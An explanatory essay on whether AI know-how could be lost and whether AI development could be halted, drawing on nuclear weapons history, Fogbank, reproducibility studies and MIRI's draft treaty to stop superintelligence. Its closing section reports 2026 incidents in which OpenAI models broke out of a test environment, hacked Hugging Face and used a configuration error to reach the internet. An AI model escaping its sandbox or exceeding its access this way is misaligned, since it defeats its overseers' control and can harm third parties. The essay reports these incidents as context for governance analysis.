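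A better method would be to choose the ideas before knowing what happened to them. Someone could list every approach in an AI textbook from 1985, note which had lost most of their researchers by 2000, and check how many have recovered since. A textbook leaves out the most obscure ideas, so this would probably overstate how often dropped ideas return in general. A later test could use the method families that Koch and Peterson found stagnant after 2013, because nobody yet knows which of them will return.

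## Can the know-how to build AI be lost?

Neural networks came back in the 1980s and again in 2012 partly because a few people had never stopped training them. If everyone had stopped, the papers would have survived, but newcomers would have had to find out for themselves how to make the networks work. Nobody has seen know-how in AI disappear on a large scale, so the best evidence on whether this could happen comes from other fields, especially nuclear weapons.

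### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

People usually say that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb. Two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that in a limited sense it could happen. Their argument, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, goes roughly like this:

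1. Some knowledge is tacit, like knowing how to ride a bicycle, and people pass it on by working together.
2. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge.
3. Skills fade without practice, and they die with the people who have them unless somebody has learned from those people.
4. So if design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, this knowledge might vanish.
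5. Nobody could then get it back by copying old documents, because the documents never contained it. They would have to go through something like the original invention again.

The conclusion is that nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Few people would dispute the first and third steps, so the argument depends on the second, and on how much of the work needs skills that nobody can write down.

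MacKenzie and Spinardi's first evidence is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists thought the hard part would be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* reports Edward Teller's recollection that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised him not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. In April 1943 a colleague could already explain the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. But Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

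MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs with up to a million lines of code, but they insisted that the programs only approximated a real explosion and people needed judgement to use them. That judgement took a long time to learn. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and the United States had only about 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War.

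The designers had a motive for saying this, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a ban is harder to justify if only tests can teach judgement. But the minority who favoured a ban agreed that judgement mattered, and so did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

### How the bomb spread

The third kind of evidence is the most useful for AI because it shows what happened when people had the instructions but not the experience. If instructions were enough, a country with a detailed description of a working bomb should have been able to copy it quickly.

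| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unknown |

The Soviet Union had a diagram and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for it at Los Alamos. Stalin gave the project the highest priority. The Soviet team still had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments, and it struggled to cast large pieces of high explosive evenly and to set them off at the same moment. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people at his design centre, but he turned out to need many times that number.

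Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory when the Americans stopped sharing information in 1946. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The blocks of explosive shrank unevenly as they set, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Planners in 1944 had imagined that one research establishment with fewer than 400 staff would cover both reactors and weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

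Later nuclear weapons programmes could buy equipment that the early ones had to build. Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, high-speed cameras and much other equipment from Western companies, and had computer programs for weapons design. By 1991, after about fifteen years, it had produced at least five designs but no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this to a lack of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been meant to supply the plutonium.

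These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Every country in the table had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took far more money and labour than designing the weapon. As the two sociologists admit, nobody can tell how long the design would have taken a team that already had the material.

In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, whose staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests failed, and the first did not knock down the tower that held the device. Dennis takes this as a sign that the staff lacked the necessary skill. But Livermore had deliberately tried something new, a core of uranium hydride instead of metal, so the failures are weak evidence about whether it could have copied a Los Alamos bomb. All the foreign programmes seem to have succeeded with their first test, which counts against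 a strong version of the argument, in which hardly anyone can build a bomb without learning from people who have already built one.

### Unwritten or unwritable?

Tacit knowledge can mean two things. One is skill that is hard to put into words, such as a worker's ability to tell from a slight haze on a metal surface that it is clean enough to bond. The other is knowledge that could be stated in a sentence but nobody has written down.

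Iran's centrifuges are an example of the second kind. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but many of their centrifuges went out of balance and disintegrated. The technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and a drop of sweat was enough to destroy a machine that spins at least 60,000 times a minute. The engineers eventually worked this out, after losing some centrifuges and probably weeks of work. From then on, anyone could pass on the lesson by telling technicians to wear gloves.

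Knowledge can also move into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Today laboratories buy a machine that does it. So the skill a task requires can fall over time, and a field that keeps turning skill into instructions and equipment loses less when people leave.

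### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence against the uninvention argument comes from Livermore itself. In 1964 American officials wanted to know how easily another country could build nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts that the laboratory hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They began in the university library. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back.

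The three handed in their design in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer later told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

This is strong evidence that a few capable people can design a simple bomb without learning from anyone who has built one. *Nautilus* goes too far in concluding that the only serious obstacle is getting plutonium or uranium, because the three physicists never built anything. They did not cast explosives or machine plutonium, jobs that gave the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. They also had help that a real newcomer would lack, since each answer from the anonymous designers relied on the experience of people who had built bombs. A country trying to revive nuclear weapons fifty years after everyone had stopped would have to run experiments to get those answers itself.

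MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of the objection. They list three reasons not to exaggerate their own conclusion:

- People would still know that a bomb is possible, so they would not give up after early failures. They would also know which designs and materials had worked.
- Related skills would survive elsewhere, for example in nuclear power stations and in companies that use shaped explosive charges.
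- The known programmes may have been needlessly ambitious. Somebody who wanted one crude bomb, and already had the material, might manage with much less.

They also concede in their newspaper article that someone prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. That leaves a claim about time and cost, which is close to the view Dennis reached in 2013. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but causes more early failures, raises the cost and delays the result.

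### Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76 submarine warhead. American factories made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped, and the government later dismantled all the facilities except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

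The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that NNSA had kept few records of the process for making Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency knew this was a risk, so it planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, the pilot plant ran short of money, and NNSA dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. NNSA's own earlier review had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

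In March 2007 the final batches turned out to be faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

People disagree about whether this was a loss of know-how. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA denied losing the knowledge but admitted that retirements had made the task harder. The Center itself blames bad management. Both had an interest in the answer. NNSA did not want to look incompetent, and disarmament groups opposed new warheads, whose supporters were citing the loss of skill as a reason to build them. The two explanations are compatible, as the agency had lost the skill and then managed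 the relearning badly.

In a 2009 article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, the Los Alamos laboratory explained why the batches were faulty. The original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the new plant's cleaner methods removed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, concludes in *Curating the Stockpile* that the government only needed to give Fogbank some attention. With hindsight that is true. The material is now as good as the original, according to NNSA, and recovering a skill that nobody had used for about 25 years took a small part of what the government spends on its warheads.

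### Tasmania

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich used Tasmania to try to explain how a whole society might lose skills. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its people, perhaps 4,000 of them, had one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that their descendants stopped doing both.

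In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich suggested that there were too few people to keep difficult skills going. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people get lucky or have a good idea and surpass it. If *N* is the number of people who learn from each other, the average skill changes in each generation by

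Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* measures how much the typical learner falls short of the teacher, and *β* how much learners differ from one another. A large group has more lucky learners, so its best person is further ahead of the average and gives the next generation more to aim for. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain a skill:

*N* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

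About 83 people are enough if *α* is five times *β*, but it takes about 4,550 if *α* is nine times *β*. So a society that shrinks or becomes isolated should lose its hardest skills first and keep the easy ones, without anyone choosing to abandon any.

Critics doubt that this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment than on the size of their population, so Tasmanians may have had little use for complicated ones. Krist Vaesen and colleagues found the evidence for a link between population size and cultural complexity weak in general in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They also questioned the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person, since children in such societies learn mostly from their parents.

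Henrich may have been right about Tasmania, but his model leaves out writing. In a society with books and computers, each generation learns from records as well as from its best teacher. The model could still apply to the unrecorded part of a skill, but the relevant population would then be the people who practise that skill, who may be very few even in a country of 300 million.

### What AI papers leave out

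Very little of the knowledge in an AI textbook could be lost. It is harder to say what else a company needs to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

Much of the work is preparing data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of the rest should be computer code, mathematics or ordinary prose. They also choose settings such as the learning rate. A full training run is too expensive to repeat many times, so they try settings on small models and judge which results will hold for a large one. That judgment is difficult because, as the comparison of transformers and LSTMs showed, a method's advantage can change greatly with scale.

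Training a large model also takes skill in keeping the machines running. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training on up to 16,000 GPUs at once. In one 54-day period, training was interrupted 466 times, or about once every three hours, and faulty hardware caused most of the unexpected interruptions. The team still kept the training going more than 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can learn the principles from a book, but only a handful of organisations own enough GPUs for them to practise on.

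Meta published these details, but its competitors often do not. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, data, hardware and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

This kind of secrecy differs from tacit knowledge, though the two are easy to confuse. Most of what OpenAI withheld probably exists as code, settings and notes on the company's computers. Someone with access could copy it in minutes, so it is more like the Iranian gloves than the worker's eye for clean metal. But secret files, unlike published ideas, exist in few copies, so they could be lost if the company fails or deletes its records.

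### How often can others repeat the results?

If AI papers contained everything a reader needs, other researchers could repeat the work from the text alone. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reported that he had tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code, and had succeeded with 63.5 per cent of them.

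Raff asked the authors for help with 50 of the papers. When they replied, he reproduced the results about 85 per cent of the time, and when they did not, only 4 per cent. This seems to be good but inconclusive evidence that papers omit things their authors know. Researchers who answer emails may also be more careful, and one person's attempts depend on his own skill and patience. But authors could evidently put the missing knowledge into an email, even though they had left it out of their papers.

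Publishing the code avoids much of the problem, as it did for AlexNet. Code also preserves details that nobody understands. If the process for making Fogbank had been software, a copy of it would have included the impurity. But an old training program may need versions of other software that no longer exist, or chips that nobody makes anymore, and replacing them could remove something that turns out to matter.

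AI systems may soon do much of this relearning themselves. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, and graded them on thousands of small steps. The best agent scored 21 per cent. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhDs and PhD students reached 41 per cent after 48 hours. The best agents are now far better than those tested, so the results are useful mainly as a lower bound. However, these were ordinary research papers, and reproducing all 20 would not show that an agent could train a frontier model, which requires skills that hardly anyone publishes.

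### Why AI know-how is probably harder to lose

There are several reasons to expect AI know-how to be more durable than the know-how for nuclear weapons.

The first is that a trained model can be copied exactly. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, and the Soviets took four years to build one. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and can run it the same day, even if they don't learn from it how to train a better model.

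AI experiments are also much cheaper than nuclear tests, and people can run small ones at home. Thousands of students train small neural networks every year. Their skills partly overlap with those needed for a frontier model, just as nuclear power stations keep alive some of the skills needed for weapons. The price of repeating old work also falls quickly. GPT-2 was OpenAI's most advanced language model in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, who used to work there, reproduced its largest version in 24 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, for $672.

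Knowing that something is possible helps as much in AI as it did with the bomb. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained it. By January 2025, about four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built R1, a model that did about as well in mathematics and programming, and had published its method. That delay was much shorter than any in the history of the bomb. However, DeepSeek already had a strong language model and a skilled team, and OpenAI suspected it of having trained on the output of OpenAI's models, so this was a case of experts catching up rather than beginners starting again.

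Finally, a language model can explain the methods used to build language models. The people who tried to make Fogbank again had few records and hardly anyone left to ask. A future engineer could ask a saved model what a puzzling setting is for and have it suggest the next experiment. Its answers would be limited by its training data, so it might be least helpful with its own developer's secret methods. It could also be wrong, but the engineer could often check its answers by running the code.

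### What could make it easier to lose

Other features of AI suggest that its know-how could be lost. Few teams have trained a frontier model, and each keeps its best methods from the others. If Henrich's model applies anywhere in AI, it applies to these teams, since the people who can learn from one another may number a few hundred inside one company. A few resignations can matter in a group that size, though people who move to a competitor also spread their know-how.

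Methods also change quickly. An expert on LSTMs in 2016 would have needed to learn a lot to train a large transformer in 2023, and few people now remember how to get the best out of an LSTM. That skill is a small loss, because hardly anyone still wants it.

A newer danger is that people hand the work to AI systems and stop practising it themselves. Something similar happened in the weapons laboratories between 1958 and 1961, when the United States stopped nuclear testing and designers had to rely on computer programs. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you start to believe your calculations, "and young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, it showed the programs had badly underestimated how much weapons deteriorate with age.

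Engineers who let an AI system write their training code and diagnose their failed runs might likewise lose the ability to tell when the system is wrong. Some of their know-how would survive in the model's weights, which are easy to copy, but they would depend on the model to use it. If a company or a government switched off its most capable models, perhaps for safety reasons, the engineers might be unable to do the work as well as their predecessors did without AI. They would have to relearn it with older models, or by hand.

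### Relearning

These cases show that relearning a technology takes time and money, in widely varying amounts, but none shows that a technology can be lost permanently. Iran took weeks to discover that it needed the gloves. Fogbank delayed the United States by a year. The Soviet Union needed four years even with the plans, though most of that effort went into producing plutonium and building an industry.

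The difficulty of recovering the know-how to build AI would depend heavily on how long people had stopped. After two or three years, nearly everyone who had trained a frontier model would still be alive and working, probably on something related, and the code would still run. They would be out of practice, but would probably need no more than a few months to recover. After thirty years, most of them would have retired. A new team would have the papers, whatever code and weights people had saved, and the knowledge that the methods had worked. It would have to rediscover many unwritten details, as researchers rediscovered backpropagation, but it could test its guesses on small models in an afternoon.

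The chips would be a bigger problem. Chips wear out, and making new ones is much more like making a nuclear weapon than like writing software. It takes extremely precise physical processes, a few very expensive factories, and staff who have spent years learning how to reduce defects. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced designs. If the factories had also been closed for thirty years, a team with perfect records of how to train a model might still have to wait a long time for the chips to train it on.

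## Can AI development be deliberately reversed?

Trying to stop AI may seem pointless because published papers last and know-how fades slowly. The usual slogan is that nobody can uninvent AI. Quillette's *The Innovation Trap* argues that profit, rivalry and national security all reward people who build powerful technologies, and that nobody can fully contain an idea once it exists or recall a technology once people use it. It concludes that a global ban on AI would probably be unenforceable from the start.

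The argument has four steps:

1. The ideas behind AI are public, and nobody can erase them.
2. Somebody will therefore always be able to build AI.
3. Anyone who can build it has strong reasons to, so somebody will.
4. Restraint is therefore futile, and only lets less careful people get there first.

Step 1 is close to true, but step 2 does not follow from it, because a government could cut off the chips, electricity or money while every paper on neural networks stayed in print. Step 3 is about incentives, which laws and inspections can change. Step 4 relies on delay being worthless, but restraint that delayed a dangerous system by twenty years might be well worth having even if somebody eventually built it.

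The essay's main example is the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union copied within four years. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, even though many others have the physicists and money to build them.

In an essay for UnHerd, the novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) lists other technologies that people invented and then gave up. A fleet of electric taxis ran in London in 1897, but its owners scrapped it within two years because the cabs were expensive, unreliable and slower than horses. Concorde stopped flying in 2003. Both failed commercially, so neither needed a ban, and electric cabs returned to London in 2019. Leaded petrol is a better comparison for deliberately reversing AI. It worked well in engines and any refinery could still make it, but governments phased it out worldwide by 2021 because lead damages the brain.

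Leaded petrol was phased out even though people still know how to make it, so a technology can fall out of use without being forgotten. Giving it up was much easier than giving up AI would be, because refiners had substitutes and no government feared that a rival with leaded petrol would dominate it. The slogan that technologies cannot be uninvented therefore settles very little, and whether AI development can be reversed depends on which parts of AI somebody could actually take away.

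### What could be undone

Deployment is the easiest part of AI development to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same day. Doing so reduces the company's revenue and disrupts customers who have built their work around the model, and both effects grow as more customers come to depend on it.

Released model weights are the hardest part of AI development to reverse. Once a developer has published them, nobody knows how many copies exist, and one hidden copy is enough to bring the model back. Governments could order websites to remove the files and forbid companies to use them, which would reduce their use without ending it. Control over chips could restrict the largest open models but not the small ones. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes 18 H100s, common AI chips with 80 gigabytes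 each, while a model with 27 billion weights fits on one.

Chips and data centres are easier to find than files. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that the largest data centres house hundreds of thousands of chips, each using about as much power as an average American home. Satellites can therefore find the buildings and their power lines. A hidden bunker running 10,000 of the most advanced chips on diesel would still need about one tanker lorry of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need twenty.

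Quillette's essay argues the opposite, that AI hardware circulates far more freely than nuclear materials. Both descriptions are partly right, because production is very concentrated but the chips already sold have many owners. If a government closed the factories, the effect would be lasting, since by the website's estimate a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. The closure would also write off hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

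A government could disband research teams too, but their members would keep their skills for years and some might move abroad. Estimates of how many people can improve AI algorithms range from hundreds to tens of thousands. In the 1990s the United States faced a similar problem with Soviet weapons scientists and helped pay for science centres in Moscow and Kiev that gave them civilian projects.

Nobody can withdraw published methods. Governments could only try to prevent new ones by making it illegal to publish them. *Why a research ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, guesses that this would deter 99.9 per cent of people. No data support that figure, and the remaining 0.1 per cent might be unusually determined.

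### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It aims to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until somebody can do it safely, which the four think could take decades. People could keep using today's AI in the meantime.

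The United States and China would lead a coalition with three main kinds of rule. The first limits training compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The cap is strict enough that the agreement would have banned R1, which DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and had already released when the draft appeared.

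Chip rules make the cap enforceable. Member countries would search for existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and they would track new chips from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time, sixteen would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A small secret group could therefore carry out a training run large enough to require monitoring, but would struggle to carry out one large enough to be banned.

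At first, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres, because the tools for remotely checking what a chip is doing are still immature. The inspectors would mainly check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Monitored training runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one would be a sign of forbidden research. Specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars, would be exempt.

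Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under such an agreement, the world would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They also say that the political will for it does not exist, so they suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

### Why a cap on compute is not enough

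The research restrictions are the most controversial part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather do without them. They include the restrictions because a compute cap limits only the computation used to train a model, and as algorithms become more efficient, developers can get the same performance from less compute.

Suppose a model needs *M* times as much compute as the cap allows, and the compute required falls by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the model needs *M*/*g*ᵗ times the cap. It becomes legal when *g*ᵗ = *M*, so

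*t* = ln *M* / ln *g*

Scher and colleagues set *g* at 3, based on an estimate of past trends. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the rate were sixfold a year.

| Compute needed today | Years until it fits under the cap, at threefold a year | At sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times the cap (about the size of DeepSeek-R1) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 4.2 | 2.6 |
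| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Each time the coalition lowers the cap by a factor of ten, it gains only another 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

The threefold rate is a rough average. The 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain is about 2.5-fold a year. Recent progress may be faster. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR measured what models can do, not how much compute they need, so its estimate doesn't translate directly into a value for *g*. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, two years of threefold gains would fit into one. The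 rate would then be ninefold a year, and a run ten times over the cap would be legal in just over a year.

To remain equally strict, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink, from sixteen today to about five next year, fewer than two the year after, and less than one in the third year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and say it would be wrong in any case.

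Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A gradual decline in the compute needed would give governments some warning that the cap was failing, but a jump might not.

Finally, somebody might find an approach that does not depend on deep learning and needs far less compute. This is the most speculative of their reasons, because no such approach is close to competing with large neural networks. But a cap based on the compute needed to train today's networks would not stop it.

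### Would a cap slow these gains?

The table assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate under a cap, so it probably understates the cap's effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from changes whose advantage grows with compute, and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop that advantage from growing. It would also keep researchers from finding methods that only help in very large models.

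But a cap would leave a lot of research possible. Anyone could still run experiments below 10²² FLOP, and a method that improves steadily across several small sizes would probably work at the largest legal size. Developers could clean their data better. They could also train small models on the outputs of large ones built before the cap, unless the research rules forbade it.

If the cap cut the rate from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a training run ten times over the limit would take 5.7 years to become legal instead of 2.1. At 1.2-fold, it would take almost 13. No government has imposed such a cap, so nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The effect would probably be small at first, while researchers used up ideas they had already tested.

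Whether the research restrictions are necessary depends on the length of the halt. A cap alone might hold AI back for several years, which would be enough time to improve security or pass laws. MIRI's team wants to be able to wait for decades, and over that long even slow gains in efficiency would defeat a fixed cap.

### Rivals and enforcement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". WPXI reports that he thinks AI has great benefits and can be built safely, and that he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. In WPXI's account, he does not base his position on a claim that ideas last forever.

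MIRI's team agrees with him about what would happen if one country stopped alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by only these two countries might last a couple of years. The team proposes bringing in all other countries by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if these fail. They also allow for escalation beyond sanctions, which presumably could include sabotage or force. Enforcing the treaty could therefore start a war, so the team has to argue that superintelligence is the greater danger.

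Secret violations may be easier to deal with than open ones. A large hidden data centre would be hard to supply, and many small ones would be hard to link together for a single training run. But a country that left the agreement would still have its chips and could start training at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but chose to keep the chips. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the rules might need a decade or more to rebuild, but nobody could use today's AI.

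Another objection is that a government able to track every AI chip and question every AI researcher could easily become oppressive. The team replies that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more, and that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. The nuclear comparison is fair for data centres but less reassuring for algorithms, because a researcher can work on them using only pencil and paper.

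### Copied weights and catching up

The agreement as it stands lets people keep using existing models, so copied weights do not defeat it. Copies would matter much more if somebody had already trained a model that was dangerous to run, or one that could do most AI research by itself. The coalition would then have to police everyone who ran a model as well as everyone who trained one. This is MIRI's main reason for wanting to stop early, since a halt cannot recall a model that has already spread.

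A pause might also lead to a sudden leap when it ended. If a three-year halt stopped only large training runs and efficiency improved threefold a year, the first run afterwards would match a pre-halt run that used 27 times as much compute, even on the same chips. Companies might also have bought many more chips by then. Society would then have to absorb several years of progress in a few months.

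Research restrictions would reduce the leap. If they cut the annual gain to 1.5-fold, the factor after three years would be 3.4. Governments could also raise the cap in stages instead of removing it. Even a complete catch-up would bring AI only to about where it would have been without the halt, so people would still have gained three years to prepare. Whether the halt would be worthwhile depends on how they used the time and on whether safety researchers can learn much without access to more advanced models.

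Some critics fear that a temporary halt would never end. MIRI's team suggests several conditions for lifting it, including several years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Whether these conditions have been met is a matter of judgement, so a government that benefited from the halt could always say that the evidence was not good enough yet. MIRI's team would accept that risk because it considers ending the halt too early much worse. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is small, or who has a disease that better AI might help to cure, could reasonably disagree.

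### How disarmament becomes hard to reverse

Researchers on nuclear disarmament also study deliberate reversal, and their usual worry is that a country will give up its weapons and then rebuild them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accepts that nothing can guarantee against this, since a state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so. He therefore treats irreversibility as a matter of degree that depends on a country's capacity to rearm and on whether it wants to.

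Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people have stopped using a technology but still have the equipment, skills and organisations to restart it easily. In strong decline, the equipment is gone, the experts have retired or died, and the remaining parts no longer fit together.

American nuclear testing shows how a deliberate halt can erode the ability to resume. The United States held its last test in 1992. In 1993 President Clinton ordered the weapons laboratories to stay ready to test again within 24 to 36 months, and they kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. Even so, a 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. The report quoted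 a former Los Alamos official who thought that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The Energy Department was more optimistic, and in 2017 still planned on six to ten months for a simple test.

After the Cold War, the US nuclear weapons programme as a whole began to decline. Officials lost interest in it, nuclear careers lost their prestige, and the closure of the Rocky Flats factory ended production of one kind of warhead. Moving the factory's work elsewhere was estimated to take at least 12 years. But the United States still wanted a nuclear arsenal, so it stopped the decline by spending heavily on laboratories and computer simulation.

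Ritchie argues that keeping a technology alive takes constant work, and so does keeping the option to restart it. On this view, AI would not stay ready for use during a ban unless people worked to maintain it. This gives some support to people who fear a permanent halt, because the ability to resume could decay without anyone intending it.

However, MIRI's agreement would keep AI in weak decline. Data centres would still run, engineers would still maintain models, and students would still train small networks. This would make the halt easier to end but also easier to break, because whatever allows AI development to resume quickly and legally also allows a cheat to resume it quickly.

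Demand for AI is also broader than demand for nuclear weapons. Only governments buy warheads, and most have promised never to own one, while AI companies have customers and shareholders all over the world. Ritchie considers stigma the strongest barrier to a technology's return, and compares nuclear weapons with practices such as slavery, which no government could easily make respectable again. AI is far from carrying that kind of stigma, and without it a ban would need constant enforcement.

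### The pauses of 2026

No government has halted AI development, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training in 2026. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. This stage follows pretraining, when the model learns from huge amounts of data.

OpenAI's pauses began after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research projects where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold,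 but smaller-scale training was under way, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. OpenAI kept the large run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and closed the several ways out they found. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the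 year. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

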